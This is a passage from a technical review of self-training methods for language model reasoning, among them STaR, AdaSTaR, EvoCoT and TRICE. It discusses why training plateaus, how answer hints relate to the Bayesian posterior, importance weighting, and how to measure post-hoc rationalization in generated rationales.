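Filtering also fills most of the training data with problems the model can already solve. In a run on ARC-C, a set of school science questions, Koh and colleagues counted how often each question entered the training data over ten rounds. Easy questions appeared 10 to 13 times and hard ones once or twice. The imbalance persists from round to round. Averaged over six datasets, 91% of the questions in the most-trained quarter were still in that quarter three rounds later, and 72% of those in the least-trained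 quarter were still in theirs.

AdaSTaR changes which problems the loop attempts. It records when it last sampled each problem and what share of the attempts were correct. In the next round, it starts with the problems it sampled least recently and, among those, the ones with the lowest success rate. It stops sampling once it has enough correct solutions for the round.

A second rule keeps a weak model from spending all its time on hard problems. If the model's training accuracy is α, AdaSTaR updates the records for only a share α² of the problems it has just sampled, starting with the hardest. At 50% accuracy, that is a quarter of them. The remaining, easier problems keep their place in the queue and come up again in the next round, but fewer repeat as the model improves.

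Koh and colleagues also tested the first rule without the second. The standard deviation below measures how unevenly training was spread over the problems:

| | Standard deviation | Average accuracy, six tests | Average without CLadder |
|---|---|---|---|
| STaR, continuing from the previous model | 1.72 | 75.9% | 72.2% |
| First rule only | 1.44 | 68.3% | 71.5% |
| Both rules (AdaSTaR) | 1.45 | 77.8% | 74.2% |

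Two versions of AdaSTaR spread training almost equally evenly, but the one that only balanced training did worse than the baseline, while full AdaSTaR did better. Most of the drop from balancing alone came from CLadder, where accuracy fell from 94.2% to 52.4%. Excluding CLadder, balancing alone lowered accuracy by 0.7 points and full AdaSTaR raised it by 2.0. So although uneven training is well documented, correcting it doesn't raise the plateau by itself, and the order of difficulty also matters.

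AdaSTaR's larger benefit is speed. It matched or beat the best accuracy of ten other methods on all six tests and used 59% less compute on average than the most accurate of them.

### Less variety and more false positives

Unlike an exact round, a round with few samples can change the relative shares of correct solutions. Suppose a model can solve a problem in several ways, the loop keeps n correct solutions, and training reproduces their frequencies exactly. The probability that two random solutions use different approaches is then multiplied, on average, by 1 − 1/n in each round. With ReST-EM's limit of ten solutions per problem, it would fall to 73% of its original value after three rounds and 35% after ten. With a single greedy solution, as in STaR, it would fall to zero after one round.

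Real fine-tuning doesn't copy the sample this closely, so the calculation shows only that repeated filtering can reduce variety even if no approach is better than another. Lost variety is unlikely to explain ReST-EM's plateau, because training raised pass@k at every k tested. The evidence for lost variety is stronger in long RLVR runs.

False positives are another suspected cause. According to *RL-STaR*, they should become rarer with each round, because correct steps from other problems outweigh them. Their share of the training data did fall in the paper's experiments, but those tasks were tiny, and the problems in them shared all their steps. In practice, the hard problems that a model solves only in later rounds may share few steps with the rest, so their false positives may persist.

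Some evidence suggests that these late additions are of lower quality. Koh and colleagues had GPT-4o check 100 rationales per method on four datasets, and found that favouring hard problems increased false positives by 9% on average. Chen, He and Zhao had another model score the reasoning behind correct answers during training. The reasoning improved on the learnable problems but stayed poor on many of the unlearnable ones. Bad rationales therefore seem to be concentrated on the hard problems. Neither experiment shows that these rationales cause test accuracy to level off.

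Some problems also have wrong answers in the dataset. In one GSM8K problem, Henry takes nine pills a day for 14 days, and the task is to calculate his total spending from the price of each pill. The reference solution gives the cost of one day, $41, without multiplying by 14. The filter therefore rejects a correct solution and accepts one that makes the same mistake. Liu and colleagues checked by hand the problems that their models persistently failed and found more than 30 such errors, about 10% of the total.

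### EvoCoT: a plateau even with known answers

If a lack of correct attempts were the only obstacle, a model trained on rationales built from the answers should keep improving. EvoCoT tests this on problems that a model has failed in all eight attempts. In the first stage, the model gets the question and the correct answer and writes a rationale connecting them. EvoCoT keeps the rationale if the model reaches the correct answer after reading it.

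The second stage uses reinforcement learning. At first, the prompt contains the question and the complete rationale, and the model only has to finish the solution. EvoCoT then makes the problem gradually harder by removing the rationale's steps one at a time, starting with the last, until the model has to solve it from the question alone. After both stages, the improved model generates new rationales to begin the next round.

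Liu and colleagues ran three rounds on models that had already gone through RLVR. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics tests.

| Model | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Qwen-1.5B | 63.6% | 64.3% | 66.7% | 65.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 51.2% | 52.2% | 53.5% | 52.9% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 19.5% | 20.2% | 20.4% | 19.3% |

All three models peaked in the second round. For Qwen2.5-7B, the drop in the third round could easily be chance. The model solved one fewer AIME problem and two fewer of 40 problems from another competition, the AMC. Because each test counts equally in the average, those three problems alone lowered it by 1.4 points, more than the whole decline. Llama3.1-8B, the weakest of the three, did get worse. Its accuracy on GSM8K fell from 80.5% to 73.3%, a loss of about 95 problems.

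Accuracy on the training problems rose from 84.6% to 89.1% for Qwen2.5-7B. Liu and colleagues report a larger increase for R1-Qwen-1.5B on the MATH training problems, from 55.7% to 87.8%, but something other than ability, such as a limit on answer length, may have lowered the first figure. Before EvoCoT, the same model scored 89.4% on the MATH test set, and models rarely do so much worse on training problems than on new ones.

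Liu and colleagues trace the plateau to the first stage. When a model can't write a valid rationale even when given the answer, the second stage has none to use. In one GSM8K problem, Jeanette can juggle three objects and learns to juggle two more each week for five weeks, so she ends up juggling 13. Qwen2.5-7B counted only four weeks of progress, got 11, and wrote that the given answer was wrong. In another attempt, it again calculated 11 but then gave 13 as the answer because the prompt required it.

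These examples show that the failure occurs, and it is consistent with the weakest model's early decline. But apart from the wrong reference answers, Liu and colleagues don't say what share of the unsolved problems it explains. Overfitting is also possible, since each round uses the same two training sets.

### What delays the plateau

ReST-EM and V-STaR showed that training between batches of samples helps more than drawing all the samples at once. Continuing from the previous round's model can help further. Neither approach provides new material once the model has solved the problems it can learn from. Adding harder problems does provide it, at least when the same procedure solves them, as with the longer sums in the STaR addition experiment. ReST-EM, V-STaR, AdaSTaR and EvoCoT all used a fixed set of training problems, so their plateaus are partly due to the limits of those sets.

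Ordering problems by difficulty has had mixed results. AdaSTaR succeeded only with such ordering. But when Chen, He and Zhao trained a model only on the easy and learnable problems, its reasoning on the unlearnable ones did not improve. Training on easier problems first presumably helps only if the model can apply what it learns to the harder ones.

Additional general training before self-training starts may be a better remedy for unlearnable problems. Chen, He and Zhao compared a Llama model of about three billion parameters with two versions trained on a further 20 billion tokens of text. In both versions, the gradients of hard problems agreed more closely with those of other problems. This suggests that progress would transfer better, but the comparison doesn't show that the unlearnable problems became learnable.

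Online reinforcement learning, such as GRPO, avoids separate rounds. Liu and colleagues compared GRPO with STaR-style fine-tuning on four models, and GRPO's average score was 2 to 14 points higher. For Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuning on its own rationales lowered the average from 40.3% to 36.9%, while GRPO raised it to 51.2%. The comparison is loose because other teams had trained and released the GRPO models. Online training doesn't remove the plateau either. After GRPO training, Qwen2.5-7B still failed 22% of the MATH training problems, and Chen, He and Zhao found all their unlearnable problems in GRPO runs.

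## Whether the answer hint reaches outside the support: the probability argument

Problems that a model never solves help to explain why self-training levels off, and STaR's answer hint is meant to supply rationales for them. In probability theory, an ideal hint would only change how likely each rationale is, so a hinted model would draw on the same rationales as an unhinted one and find the correct ones sooner. Putting the answer in a prompt does something different from this ideal form of hinting, so the argument doesn't show that STaR's hint can't supply new rationales.

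### What an ideal hint would do

Let p(r | x) be the probability that the unhinted model writes rationale r for problem x, and let p(y | x, r) be the probability that it then gives the correct answer y. Bayes' rule gives the probability of each rationale once we know that the answer is y:

p(r | x, y) = p(r | x) · p(y | x, r) / p(y | x)

Statisticians call this distribution the posterior. Its denominator is the model's overall probability of answering correctly. If each rationale leads either always or never to y, the posterior is the distribution from the E-step of ReST-EM. It therefore gives zero probability to any rationale that has zero probability without the hint, and the rationales that lead to y keep their relative probabilities.

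As an example with invented numbers, suppose a model can reach the correct answer to a problem in only two ways. It writes a sound rationale with probability 1 in 10,000, and a hollow one, which asserts the answer without deriving it, with probability 1 in 1,000,000. The posterior probability is then about 99% for the sound rationale and 1% for the hollow one.

With enough attempts, filtered sampling gives the same shares. *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL* (2025) identifies this filtering as rejection sampling, a standard way to draw from a distribution that is hard to sample directly. In *Variational Reasoning for Language Models*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) show that the posterior is the optimum for fine-tuning on the filtered samples.

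An ideal hint, one that made the model sample from the posterior, would therefore produce the same training data as unlimited filtered sampling and would only reduce the number of attempts. In the example, filtering takes about 9,900 attempts to find one correct rationale, and the ideal hint takes one. This matters for a loop that makes 64 attempts per problem, because both rationales lie outside its empirical support. The hint would let that loop find the sound one, which a loop with enough samples would find without a hint.

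Even an ideal hint doesn't always make better reasoning more likely. *Efficient LLM Reasoning via Variational Posterior Guidance with Efficiency Awareness* (2026) proves that rationales from the posterior score at least as well on average as unhinted ones if a rationale's quality does not correlate negatively with its chance of reaching the reference answer. That condition can fail when the answer key is wrong, as in the GSM8K problem about Henry's pills. Sound reasoning then reaches a different answer from the key, and an ideal hint would make the mistaken reasoning more likely.

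### Why a hinted prompt does not sample the posterior

To sample a rationale from the posterior left to right, a model would have to weight each next token's probability by the chance of reaching y after that token. Computing that chance requires summing over every possible continuation. Hu, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Amortizing intractable inference in large language models*, point out that the joint probability of a finished rationale and its answer is easy to compute, unlike these next-token probabilities. They therefore fine-tune a model to write each rationale with probability roughly proportional to this joint probability.

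A hinted prompt skips this work and runs the same network on a different text, in which the answer comes before the rationale. The network's predictions for that text come from its earlier training and need not agree with Bayes' rule. In the example above, a hinted prompt might produce the sound rationale 30% of the time and the hollow one 70% of the time, perhaps because explanations that follow a stated answer often just restate it.

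Several later methods nevertheless use a hinted prompt to estimate the posterior. *In-Token Rationality Optimization* (2025) trains the unhinted model to imitate the hinted one, with an objective that it says encourages the model to broaden its support. The exact posterior could not broaden strict support, because it gives zero probability to any reasoning that has zero probability under the unhinted model. *Efficient Paths and Dense Rewards* (2026) acknowledges a mismatch, because a network that reads the answer first processes it without having seen any of the reasoning. It tries to reduce the effect by prompting for reasoning that appears "natural and self-derived".

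The prompt in *RAVR* (Lin, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) goes further by requiring a first-person monologue that reads like a discovery in real time and never reveals that the writer knew the answer. A true posterior sample would not need this instruction, because it would already be text the model could plausibly write without the hint.

STaR's results also contradict the assumption that a hinted prompt samples from the posterior. When a rationale fully determines the answer, every rationale in the posterior leads to the correct answer. But even with the correct answer in its prompt, GPT-J still failed at least 98% of the GSM8K problems it had failed without the hint, so the posterior would exclude nearly all of these hinted attempts.

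Hints can still be useful. Lin and colleagues took 50 hard questions that Qwen3-1.7B had failed in all eight attempts and supplied the answers. For more than half of the questions, the model then wrote reasoning that GPT-5 judged to be coherent and to conceal the hint. But by the same 95% bound that Wu and colleagues used, eight failures are compatible with a true success rate of up to 31%, so the model might have solved many of these questions without hints if given more attempts. GPT-5 also did not assess how likely the model was to write the same reasoning without the answer.

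*RAVR* also proves that knowing the answer raises the average chance of reaching it. If s is the chance that a single rationale leads to the answer, and μ is the average of s over unhinted rationales, then the average of s under the posterior is μ + Var(s)/μ, which is never below μ. The proof covers the exact posterior but not the prompt used in its place.

### The weight that STaR leaves out

Since rationalization samples from the hinted model but trains the unhinted one, Zelikman and colleagues suggest viewing it as an off-policy estimate of STaR's objective, the expected reward. If q(r | x, y) is the hinted model's distribution, such an estimate normally corrects for the difference between the two with importance weights:

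w(r) = p(r, y | x) / q(r | x, y), where p(r, y | x) = p(r | x) · p(y | x, r)

The numerator is the probability that the unhinted model writes the rationale and then the correct answer. The denominator is the probability that the hinted model writes the rationale. Multiplying each sample's gradient by w(r) and averaging over q gives

E_q[ w(r) · ∇log p(r, y | x) ] = Σ_r p(r, y | x) · ∇log p(r, y | x) = ∇p(y | x)

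because q cancels. With these weights, hinted samples give the same average gradient as unlimited unhinted ones, as long as q gives some probability to every correct rationale. For the two rationales in the example, the numbers are:

| | Sound rationale | Hollow rationale |
|---|---|---|
| Unhinted probability | 0.0001 | 0.000001 |
| Share in the posterior | 99% | 1% |
| Share with the hinted prompt | 30% | 70% |
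| Importance weight | 0.00033 | 0.0000014 |
| Weight in STaR | 1 | 1 |

The sound rationale gets about 233 times as much weight as the hollow one. This makes up for how rarely the hinted prompt produces the sound rationale and restores the 100-to-1 ratio.

STaR applies no such weight, so a hinted rationale that passes the answer check counts as much as any other example, however unlikely the unhinted model was to write it. If the hinted samples came in the proportions above, 70% of the training examples for this problem would be hollow, compared with 1% under the posterior. Accuracy on the training problem would not reveal the difference, because a model that learned either mixture perfectly would always answer correctly.

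Omitting the importance weight also lets STaR move a model beyond its empirical support. With the weight, a hinted sample for this problem would count on average for about one ten-thousandth of an ordinary example, no more than the problem contributes under unhinted sampling. Without it, the sample counts in full, as would a rationale with an unhinted probability of 10^−30, which no realistic amount of unhinted sampling would find. The same omission biases STaR away from what unlimited unhinted sampling would teach. This bias need not be harmful, because another hinted prompt might favor sound rationales even more strongly than the posterior does.

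In principle, dividing both weights by p(y | x) gives hard problems more influence without changing the balance between rationales. The weights become 3.3 for the sound rationale and 0.014 for the hollow one. Training then follows the gradient of log p(y | x), so the problem has its full influence but the hollow rationale has almost none. STaR could not do this simply by adding weights, because its greedy decoding produces only one hinted rationale per problem, and if that rationale is hollow, no weight can recover the sound one.

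### Why the weights are hard to use

Importance weights become unstable for long texts because each weight is the product of one ratio per token. If each token in a 1,000-token rationale is 10% less probable without the hint, the ratio for the whole text is 0.9^1000, or about 10^−46. If each token is 20% less probable, the ratio is about 10^−97. A method that compares these two rationales gives practically all the weight to the first.

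Zhou and colleagues therefore replace the ratio for the whole text with its geometric mean per token, which would be 0.9 and 0.8 in this case. They acknowledge that this reduces the variance but adds some bias. A difference of 51 orders of magnitude shrinks to 12.5%, so rationales that the unhinted model would almost never write keep most of their influence. *Coupled Variational Reinforcement Learning for Language Model General Reasoning* (2025), whose method mixes hinted and unhinted samples, also uses importance sampling to correct for the mismatch.

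Zhou and colleagues' method worked better with the hint. Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, averaged 55.7% accuracy on five mathematics tests with the hint and 48.2% without it. However, the model also trained on rationales from two stronger models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and training on those rationales alone gave 51.4%. The comparison shows that hinted samples were more useful than unhinted ones in this system, but not that a model can teach itself this way.

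In *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference*, Phan, Hoffman and colleagues (2023) report two failures with importance weights. They trained a hinted model, the guide, alongside the unhinted one, and weighted each sample relative to the others in its group. In some runs, the rationales shrank until they were empty, because each token usually lowered the weight a little, which favored shorter ones.

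Careful tuning sometimes prevented this, but the guide then learned to write almost what the unhinted model would have written and add the correct answer at the end. In one problem, Josh buys a house for $80,000 and spends $50,000 on repairs, which increase its value by 150%. The guide calculated a loss of $10,000 and then gave the correct answer, a profit of $70,000. In one run, Phan and colleagues measured a difference between the two models' distributions of 0.61 nats before the final answer and 42.5 nats in the answer itself. On average, the text the guide wrote before the answer was therefore about 1.8 times as probable under the guide as under the unhinted model, and the answer was about 10^18 times as probable.

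An exact weight would almost eliminate such a text. But relative weights add up to one, so if every correct sample in a group is hollow, the hollow samples share the full weight. With the 70% share in the invented example, this would happen in 24% of groups of four. This may partly explain why the guide's pasted answers survived.

### How TRICE samples the posterior

Phan and colleagues instead developed TRICE, which uses hints only to get started. It stores one rationale for each training problem, and the first can come from a hinted prompt. Whenever the problem comes up, the current model writes a new rationale without the hint. The new rationale replaces the stored one only if it leads to the correct answer. The model then trains on the stored rationale if it is correct.

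This procedure is a form of Markov chain Monte Carlo, a family of methods that sample a difficult distribution through repeated random updates. The general rule accepts a new rationale with probability

min( 1, p(y | x, r_new) / p(y | x, r_old) )

When every rationale is either right or wrong, a correct new rationale always replaces the stored one, and a wrong one never replaces a correct one. If the model stayed fixed, the stored rationale would be a correct sample from the unhinted model from the first successful replacement on, so it would follow the posterior. TRICE therefore needs no importance weights.

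The first replacement takes 1/p(y | x) attempts on average, or about 9,900 in the invented example. In the experiments on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of 27 difficult reasoning tasks, most tasks had 150 training questions, and each question came up about 107 times. A problem as hard as the invented one would have had only about a 1% chance of a replacement if the model had not improved. Until a replacement comes, TRICE trains on the hinted rationale with full weight, as STaR does. This makes the hinted rationale more probable without the hint, so the posterior shifts toward it. TRICE therefore corrects the bias best on problems that the model can already solve fairly often.

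A second version also learns from wrong attempts. It subtracts part of the new attempt's gradient, in proportion to the model's estimated success rate. This makes wrong rationales less likely and the training signal less noisy. Phan and colleagues tested both versions on the medium-sized PaLM 2-M. They trained only a short sequence of vectors placed before the prompt and left the model's parameters unchanged.

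| Accuracy with greedy decoding | BIG-Bench Hard | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| STaR | 62.0% | 53.5% |
| Filtered sampling, four attempts at a time | 64.6% | 77.9% |
| TRICE | 67.8% | 72.8% |
| TRICE, also using wrong attempts | 72.8% | 74.7% |

TRICE clearly beat STaR on both benchmarks. By the end of training, it had found a correct rationale for almost 99% of the BIG-Bench Hard training problems, compared with 91.6% for STaR. On GSM8K, filtered sampling was about three points better than TRICE, although Phan and colleagues conclude that TRICE outperforms filtered sampling too.

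TRICE's lead over STaR is weak evidence about the effect of removing the bias from hints, because STaR also trained for many steps on one fixed set of greedy rationales, while TRICE kept sampling new ones. Phan and colleagues found that STaR had learned to reproduce its rationales almost word for word, which suggests overfitting. They describe the different use of hints as a minor difference between the methods. On GSM8K, TRICE did not use hints. Phan and colleagues had tried starting from hinted rationales, but the model learned more slowly and ended up with worse results. They suspect that seeing the answer sometimes leads a model to write untrustworthy explanations.

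### What one failed greedy attempt shows

STaR's experiments can't show whether GPT-J could have produced the hinted rationales without hints, because the method gives a hint after a single failed greedy attempt. Suppose a solution depends on one uncertain token, and the model gives the correct token a probability of 45% and a wrong token 55%. Greedy decoding will fail every time, but four random samples will include a correct solution 91% of the time. STaR would still give a hint for this problem.

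Even the addition experiment does not settle the question. Before training, GPT-J solved fewer than 1% of two-digit sums. If each sample had a 0.5% chance of being correct, whatever the sum, about 460 samples per sum would give a 90% chance of finding a correct scratchpad. The later jump to 32% would then count as sharpening if the loop drew that many samples per sum, and as expansion if it drew far fewer.

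Zelikman and colleagues tried random sampling in place of hints, at temperatures such as 0.5 and 0.7, and found that it led to correct answers through bad reasoning much more often. In arithmetic, models trained on these samples produced meaningless scratchpads. That is a reason not to train on such samples, but it doesn't show that they contained no sound rationales.

A direct test would sample thousands of unhinted attempts at each problem the model solved only with a hint, and check the reasoning as well as the answer. Computing how probable each hinted rationale is without the hint would not be enough, because the model may reach the answer through a different rationale.

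## Rationales that justify a known answer without deriving it

A model given the correct answer in its prompt can write a rationale that ends in that answer without deriving it. Researchers call this post-hoc rationalization. If the rationale passes the answer check, it becomes a false positive, a training example with the right answer and wrong or irrelevant reasoning. Self-training without hints produces false positives too, but a hint makes them harder to filter out.

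### What the answer check can still catch

Suppose that a share g of a model's rationales is sound, that every sound rationale passes the check, and that an unsound one passes with probability f. The share of false positives among the accepted rationales is then

(1 − g) · f / (g + (1 − g) · f)

Suppose g, the share of rationales that are sound, is 30%. If the answer is a number that unsound reasoning reaches 1% of the time, about 2% of the accepted rationales are false positives. On a five-option question, where a blind guess is right 20% of the time, the share is 32%. CommonsenseQA is slightly worse, because simple heuristics such as choosing the option closest in meaning to the question score about 30% without any reasoning. If the prompt contains the answer and the model always copies it, f is 100% and the check removes nothing, so the share of false positives is 70%, the same as the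 share of unsound rationales before filtering.

Real models don't always copy the given answer, since GPT-J failed many times even with a hint. But the attempts that fail the answer check aren't necessarily the worst ones. In the EvoCoT problem about juggling, both attempts calculated 11, but the given answer was 13. A plain answer check would reject the attempt that kept 11 and accept the one that switched to 13 at the end.

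### Hollow rationales in the STaR experiments

Zelikman and colleagues collected CommonsenseQA rationales that reached the correct answer through poor reasoning. Commonly, the rationale restates what the question asks for and asserts that the chosen option fits. When asked what someone might get from learning about science, the model wrote that the answer must be something one would get from learning about science, that learning about science would increase knowledge, and that the answer is therefore increased knowledge. Other rationales contain a true but useless statement. When asked where a small dog is likely to be barking after a squirrel runs home, the model wrote that squirrels are not small dogs and concluded that the answer is a tree.

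This collection covers all the experiments, so it doesn't show how many failures came from hints. The effect of a hint is clearest in the runs that left hints in some training examples. On the question about the man waiting for his wife to arrive from France, the model wrote that people can wait for flights at an airport, then answered "train station", which matched the answer key.

The STaR paper also prints ten randomly chosen hinted rationales that GPT-J wrote before any fine-tuning. Three of them give no reason for the answer. One, for example, is that the answer must be something that would hide a snake, so it is a thick forest. Three more state a fact that doesn't support the marked option. One of these concludes that courthouses stand in the center of town because the capital city is the location of a state's capital. The other four give a relevant reason, though often a weak one.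 Ten examples are too few to estimate how common each kind is.

Zelikman and colleagues write that these arguments look more like template-matching than reasoning, since the model had failed the same questions without the hint. But they judge the arguments to be about as good as the rationales GPT-J wrote without hints, some of which are also empty, such as that the answer must be a place where fungus grows, so it is a cave. Without a hint, however, the model at least had to pick the answer itself.

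Even without hints, a model can reach the right answer to a word problem through faulty reasoning. When a STaR-trained model solved a GSM8K problem in far fewer steps than the reference solution, it had usually made mistakes and reached the right number by accident. But some short solutions were valid. In one problem, a van carries 180 bottles of three kinds, and the driver leaves half of each kind at the first house. The reference solution works through each kind separately, while the model divided 180 by 2. A filter that rejected short solutions would have discarded this valid one.

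### Do hints or random samples cause more bad reasoning?

In STaR, Zelikman and colleagues preferred hints to random sampling, which had led to correct answers with bad reasoning. Singh and colleagues blamed hints for the same problem, so they left them out of ReST-EM and sampled at a temperature of 0.7, one of those that had failed in STaR.

Neither group published much evidence. The STaR paper has one paragraph on the subject, without figures. The ReST-EM paper has one sentence about preliminary experiments, which doesn't name the model, the task or the form of the hint. Neither paper gives a false-positive rate for either approach.

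Both findings could be right, because the two groups probably made different comparisons. Zelikman and colleagues compared random sampling with a single greedy attempt, while Singh and colleagues presumably compared hints with random sampling. Hints and repeated sampling both add problems that the model finds hard, where its reasoning is likely to be worst. Repeated sampling also makes it more likely that the model reaches a correct answer by luck. Ten blind guesses at a five-option question include the right answer 89% of the time. If unsound reasoning reaches the answer to a mathematics problem in 1% of attempts, 32 attempts will produce at least one false positive 28% of the time.

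GPT-J may write meaningless scratchpads in arithmetic because it has learned to add without them, as the version fine-tuned to write sums directly did. A sample with a garbled scratchpad and a correct sum would pass the check, and training on such samples could teach the model to ignore the scratchpad. The paper doesn't test this explanation. Guessing can't explain the meaningless scratchpads, because a guess almost never gives the correct sum of two long numbers.

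Differences between the models may also matter. Random sampling probably causes more errors in a weak model such as GPT-J, which often gives substantial probability to wrong tokens. Singh and colleagues used PaLM 2, which was much stronger and could tolerate more randomness. A stronger model may also be better at adjusting its reasoning to reach a known answer. GPT-J could hardly do this on GSM8K, so hints could create few false positives there.

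The tasks also differ, since a hinted model has few places to go wrong in an addition scratchpad but has to invent most of the solution to a competition problem. Koh and colleagues and Phan and colleagues both got poor results with hints in mathematics, which fits this concern, but neither group compared false-positive rates for hints and sampling. To settle the question, researchers would have to give one model the same failed problems and the same compute with each method, then check the reasoning in the accepted rationales.

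### Three measures of anchoring

Another approach is to measure anchoring, which is how much a rationale depends on an answer that was visible while the model wrote it. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, studied models that receive a question Q and a finished response A and write a rationale R connecting them. Student models then train on these rationales. This creates the same problem as in STaR, because the rationale comes from p(R | Q, A) but the student will have to reason from Q alone.

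However, the questions here come from LMArena, a website where people compare chatbots, and A is a complete chat response rather than a short final answer. Qwen3-Max, a large language model, wrote and repeatedly revised it. A contains far more information than STaR's hint, and the same question usually has many other good responses.

Lexical anchoring measures how much of the response's vocabulary reappears in the rationale:

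A_lex = Σ_w idf(w) · min( n_R(w), n_A(w) ) / Σ_w idf(w) · n_A(w)

The sums run over the content words w of the response that don't occur in the question. n_R(w) and n_A(w) are the number of times w occurs in the rationale and in the response, and idf(w) is a weight, larger for rarer words. If a response adds two words with weights of 5 and 2, and the rationale contains only the second, lexical anchoring is 2/7, or 29%.

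Trajectory anchoring measures how much easier the rationale's next token is to predict when the response is visible:

A_traj = (1/T) · Σ_t [ H( p(· | Q, R_<t) ) − H( p(· | Q, A, R_<t) ) ]

T is the length of the rationale in tokens, R_<t is the part before token t, and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If four next tokens are equally likely without the response and two are equally likely with it, the entropy falls from 2 bits to 1, so this position contributes 1 bit. To save compute, Peng and colleagues measured the difference at only five points in each rationale.

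The formula compares only amounts of uncertainty, so it can miss a change in which option the model favors. If a model gives "add" a probability of 90% without the response and "subtract" 90% with it, the entropy may be the same in both cases. Peng and colleagues therefore also report measures that compare the two distributions directly, and these rank the main methods in nearly the same order as the formula does.

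Probabilistic anchoring measures how much the finished rationale helps to predict the response. Let ℓ(A | C) be the average log-probability per token of the response in context C, using base-2 logarithms. Then

A_prob = [ ℓ(A | Q, R) − ℓ(A | Q) ] / [ −ℓ(A | Q) ], limited to values from 0 to 1

If the response has an average surprise of 2 bits per token given the question alone, and 1.8 bits after the rationale, probabilistic anchoring is 10%.

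### Telling the model to hide the answer

The obvious remedy is to forbid the model to reveal the answer, as the prompt in *RAVR* does. Peng and colleagues compared a neutral prompt, one that told the model not to state or hint at the response, and a stricter version that threatened punishment. Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a small reasoning model, wrote the rationales, and they scored 5,000 per method. In the table, lower scores are better, and 0 corresponds to rationales written without access to the response. The last row shows their own remedy, in which the model first writes an outline.

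| Prompt | Lexical | Trajectory | Probabilistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 41.9 | 47.5 | 52.3 |
| Hide the response | 40.2 | 52.5 | 50.6 |
| Hide the response, strict version | 40.5 | 52.7 | 49.4 |
| Skeleton first | 30.3 | 33.3 | 40.8 |

Telling the model to hide the response slightly reduced the overlap in words but raised trajectory anchoring by about 11%. Peng and colleagues compare this to the psychological finding that people who try not to think of a white bear think of it more. They suggest that the model has to keep track of the response to avoid it. They did not test this by examining the model's internal activity, though they list predictions that such a test could check. A simpler explanation may be enough, since the words the model avoids depend on the response, and knowing the response therefore makes the rationale easier to predict.

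The increase is also less certain than the headline result suggests. With Qwen3-8B, trajectory anchoring rose only from 49.6 to 50.8 under the ordinary instruction and to 50.4 under the strict one. The lexical scores were identical to those in the first experiment, which suggests that the larger model scored the same rationales instead of writing new ones. An earlier version of the study also seemed to show that suppression backfired, using a measure based on how uncertainty varies over a rationale, but Peng and colleagues report that this result did not hold after they recalibrated the measure. The safer conclusion is that hiding the answer did not reduce the model's dependence on it.

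### Writing a skeleton first

Peng and colleagues propose Structural Skeleton-guided Reasoning (SSR) as a remedy. The model first writes a skeleton, a numbered outline in which each step has one of eight labels, such as planning, retrieval, inference, evaluation or backtracking. Each step also has a short summary of what to do that leaves out the result, for example "calculate the ratio" instead of "calculate 0.5". The model then follows the skeleton to write the full rationale.

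The skeleton is meant to limit how much information about the response it can carry. A choice among eight labels carries at most log₂ 8 = 3 bits, so the labels in a ten-step skeleton carry at most 30 bits. The number of steps and the summaries can reveal more. But the model still sees the response while it writes the full rationale, so this limit doesn't apply to the finished text. Raw lexical anchoring was 4.7% in the skeletons and 11.4% in the rationales written from them.

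SSR reduced all three kinds of anchoring, but most of the dependence on the response remained. The raw trajectory score was 2.3 for rationales written without the response, 31.5 with the neutral prompt and 22.8 with SSR, so SSR removed about 30% of the difference. In another test, Peng and colleagues kept the question but changed the response, then had the model write a new rationale. On a word-overlap scale from 0 to 1, the rationale changed by 0.81 with the neutral prompt and 0.80 with SSR.

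### What students learned from the rationales

Peng and colleagues tested whether less anchored rationales make better training data. They had the much larger Qwen3-235B write rationales for 100,000 questions and fine-tuned several smaller models on them. In a variant they call SSR-D, they also fine-tuned a version of Qwen3-235B to write in the SSR format more reliably, and trained students on its output. The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B.

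| Training rationales | ArenaHard (open-ended requests) | MultiChallenge (long conversations) | GPQA-Diamond (science) | AIME 2025 (mathematics) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training on rationales | no figure given | no figure given | 58.1 | 70.0 |
| Neutral prompt | 50.8 | 38.2 | 49.5 | 33.3 |
| Hide the response, strict version | 52.8 | 33.0 | 51.2 | 33.3 |
| SSR | 56.3 | 39.4 | 53.2 | 40.0 |
| SSR-D | 59.5 | 41.2 | 56.6 | 44.2 |

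SSR and SSR-D beat the other prompts on all four tests, and SSR-D scored highest on every test for all four students in the main comparison. Completing the skeleton before writing the reasoning seems to matter, because SSR-D's ArenaHard score fell from 59.5 to 52.2 when the model alternated between skeleton steps and reasoning.

Training on any of these rationales made Qwen3-8B much worse at mathematics. Peng and colleagues argue that a model trained on reasoning written toward a known answer learns a confident, linear style that fails when the model doesn't know the answer in advance. But they note that the training questions included little AIME-level mathematics. Fine-tuning on ordinary chat data might have done similar harm. To separate the two effects, they would need the AIME score of a student trained on rationales written for the same questions without access to the response, but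 they don't report one.

They do report such a comparison on ArenaHard, with 16,000 training questions. When Qwen3-Max-Preview reasoned without seeing a response, the score was 45.2, compared with 44.0 when it saw the response under the neutral prompt. With Kimi 2.5 as the teacher, the scores were 37.8 and 35.4. Seeing the response under the neutral prompt thus lowered the score on open-ended requests by 1.2 and 2.4 points. SSR scored higher than ordinary reasoning with both teachers, so access to a good response can also help.

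The evidence linking anchoring to student performance is indirect. Peng and colleagues measured anchoring in rationales by small Qwen models, but the students trained on rationales by Qwen3-235B. The anchoring measures also don't predict every result. The strict instruction to hide the response raised trajectory anchoring, yet the student trained on those rationales did better on ArenaHard, and worse on MultiChallenge, than the student trained on rationales from the neutral instruction. SSR-D has no anchoring scores in the main comparison, and its training began with rationales by the stronger Qwen3-Max, which may account for part of its lead. Its published training objective also includes the response in the student's input, which seems to reintroduce the mismatch that the method is meant to reduce.

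Independent ratings of rationale quality are more direct evidence for the skeleton. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 were shown only the question and the rationale, and rated 500 rationales per method on whether they stood on their own as derivations. Both rated SSR above the neutral and suppression prompts, and SSR-D above SSR. This tests reasoning better than the human evaluation in the STaR paper. There, people judged how well an explanation justified an answer they already knew was correct, and a post-hoc rationale can do that very well.

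### Good reasoning also predicts its answer

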